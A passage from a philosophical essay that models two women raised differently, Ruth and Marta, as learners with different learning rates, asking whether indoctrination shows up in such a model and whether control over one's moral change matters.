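Ruth and Marta may differ in how they would learn from new experience. Suppose that keeping promises starts to go badly, with outcomes worth −1. At a learning rate of 0.2, the value Ruth gives to keeping promises falls below 0 after three such outcomes. If the sect has taught Marta to explain away bad outcomes, so that she learns from them at a rate of only 0.01, her value is still about 0.84. This difference in rate is the best candidate in the model, since indoctrination often makes people hard to persuade. However, a learner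 whose rate falls as 1/*n* also reaches 0.01 after a hundred tries, through experience alone. And we wouldn't think better of someone's education if three profitable betrayals were enough to make her disloyal. A sect may also want its members to have a high rate, so that they change their minds as soon as the leader does.

Ammann cares about something in the girls' past. A larger model could include the lessons themselves, with leaving as an available action. Ruth would have faced no penalty for leaving, while Marta would have received a reward of −10. The model would then represent Marta as having had less control, even if nothing in her present policy, values or learning rate showed it.

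Whether someone controlled a change in their morals doesn't determine whether it was an improvement. The sect may have taught Marta to keep promises that she ought to keep, and a free adult can become cruel through his own reading and arguing. Ammann accepts this distinction, and would oppose pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful unless people could back out. Someone who cares more about ending wars than about self-determination would press it. A member of Marta's sect could similarly agree with every number in the larger model and still think that she had the better upbringing.
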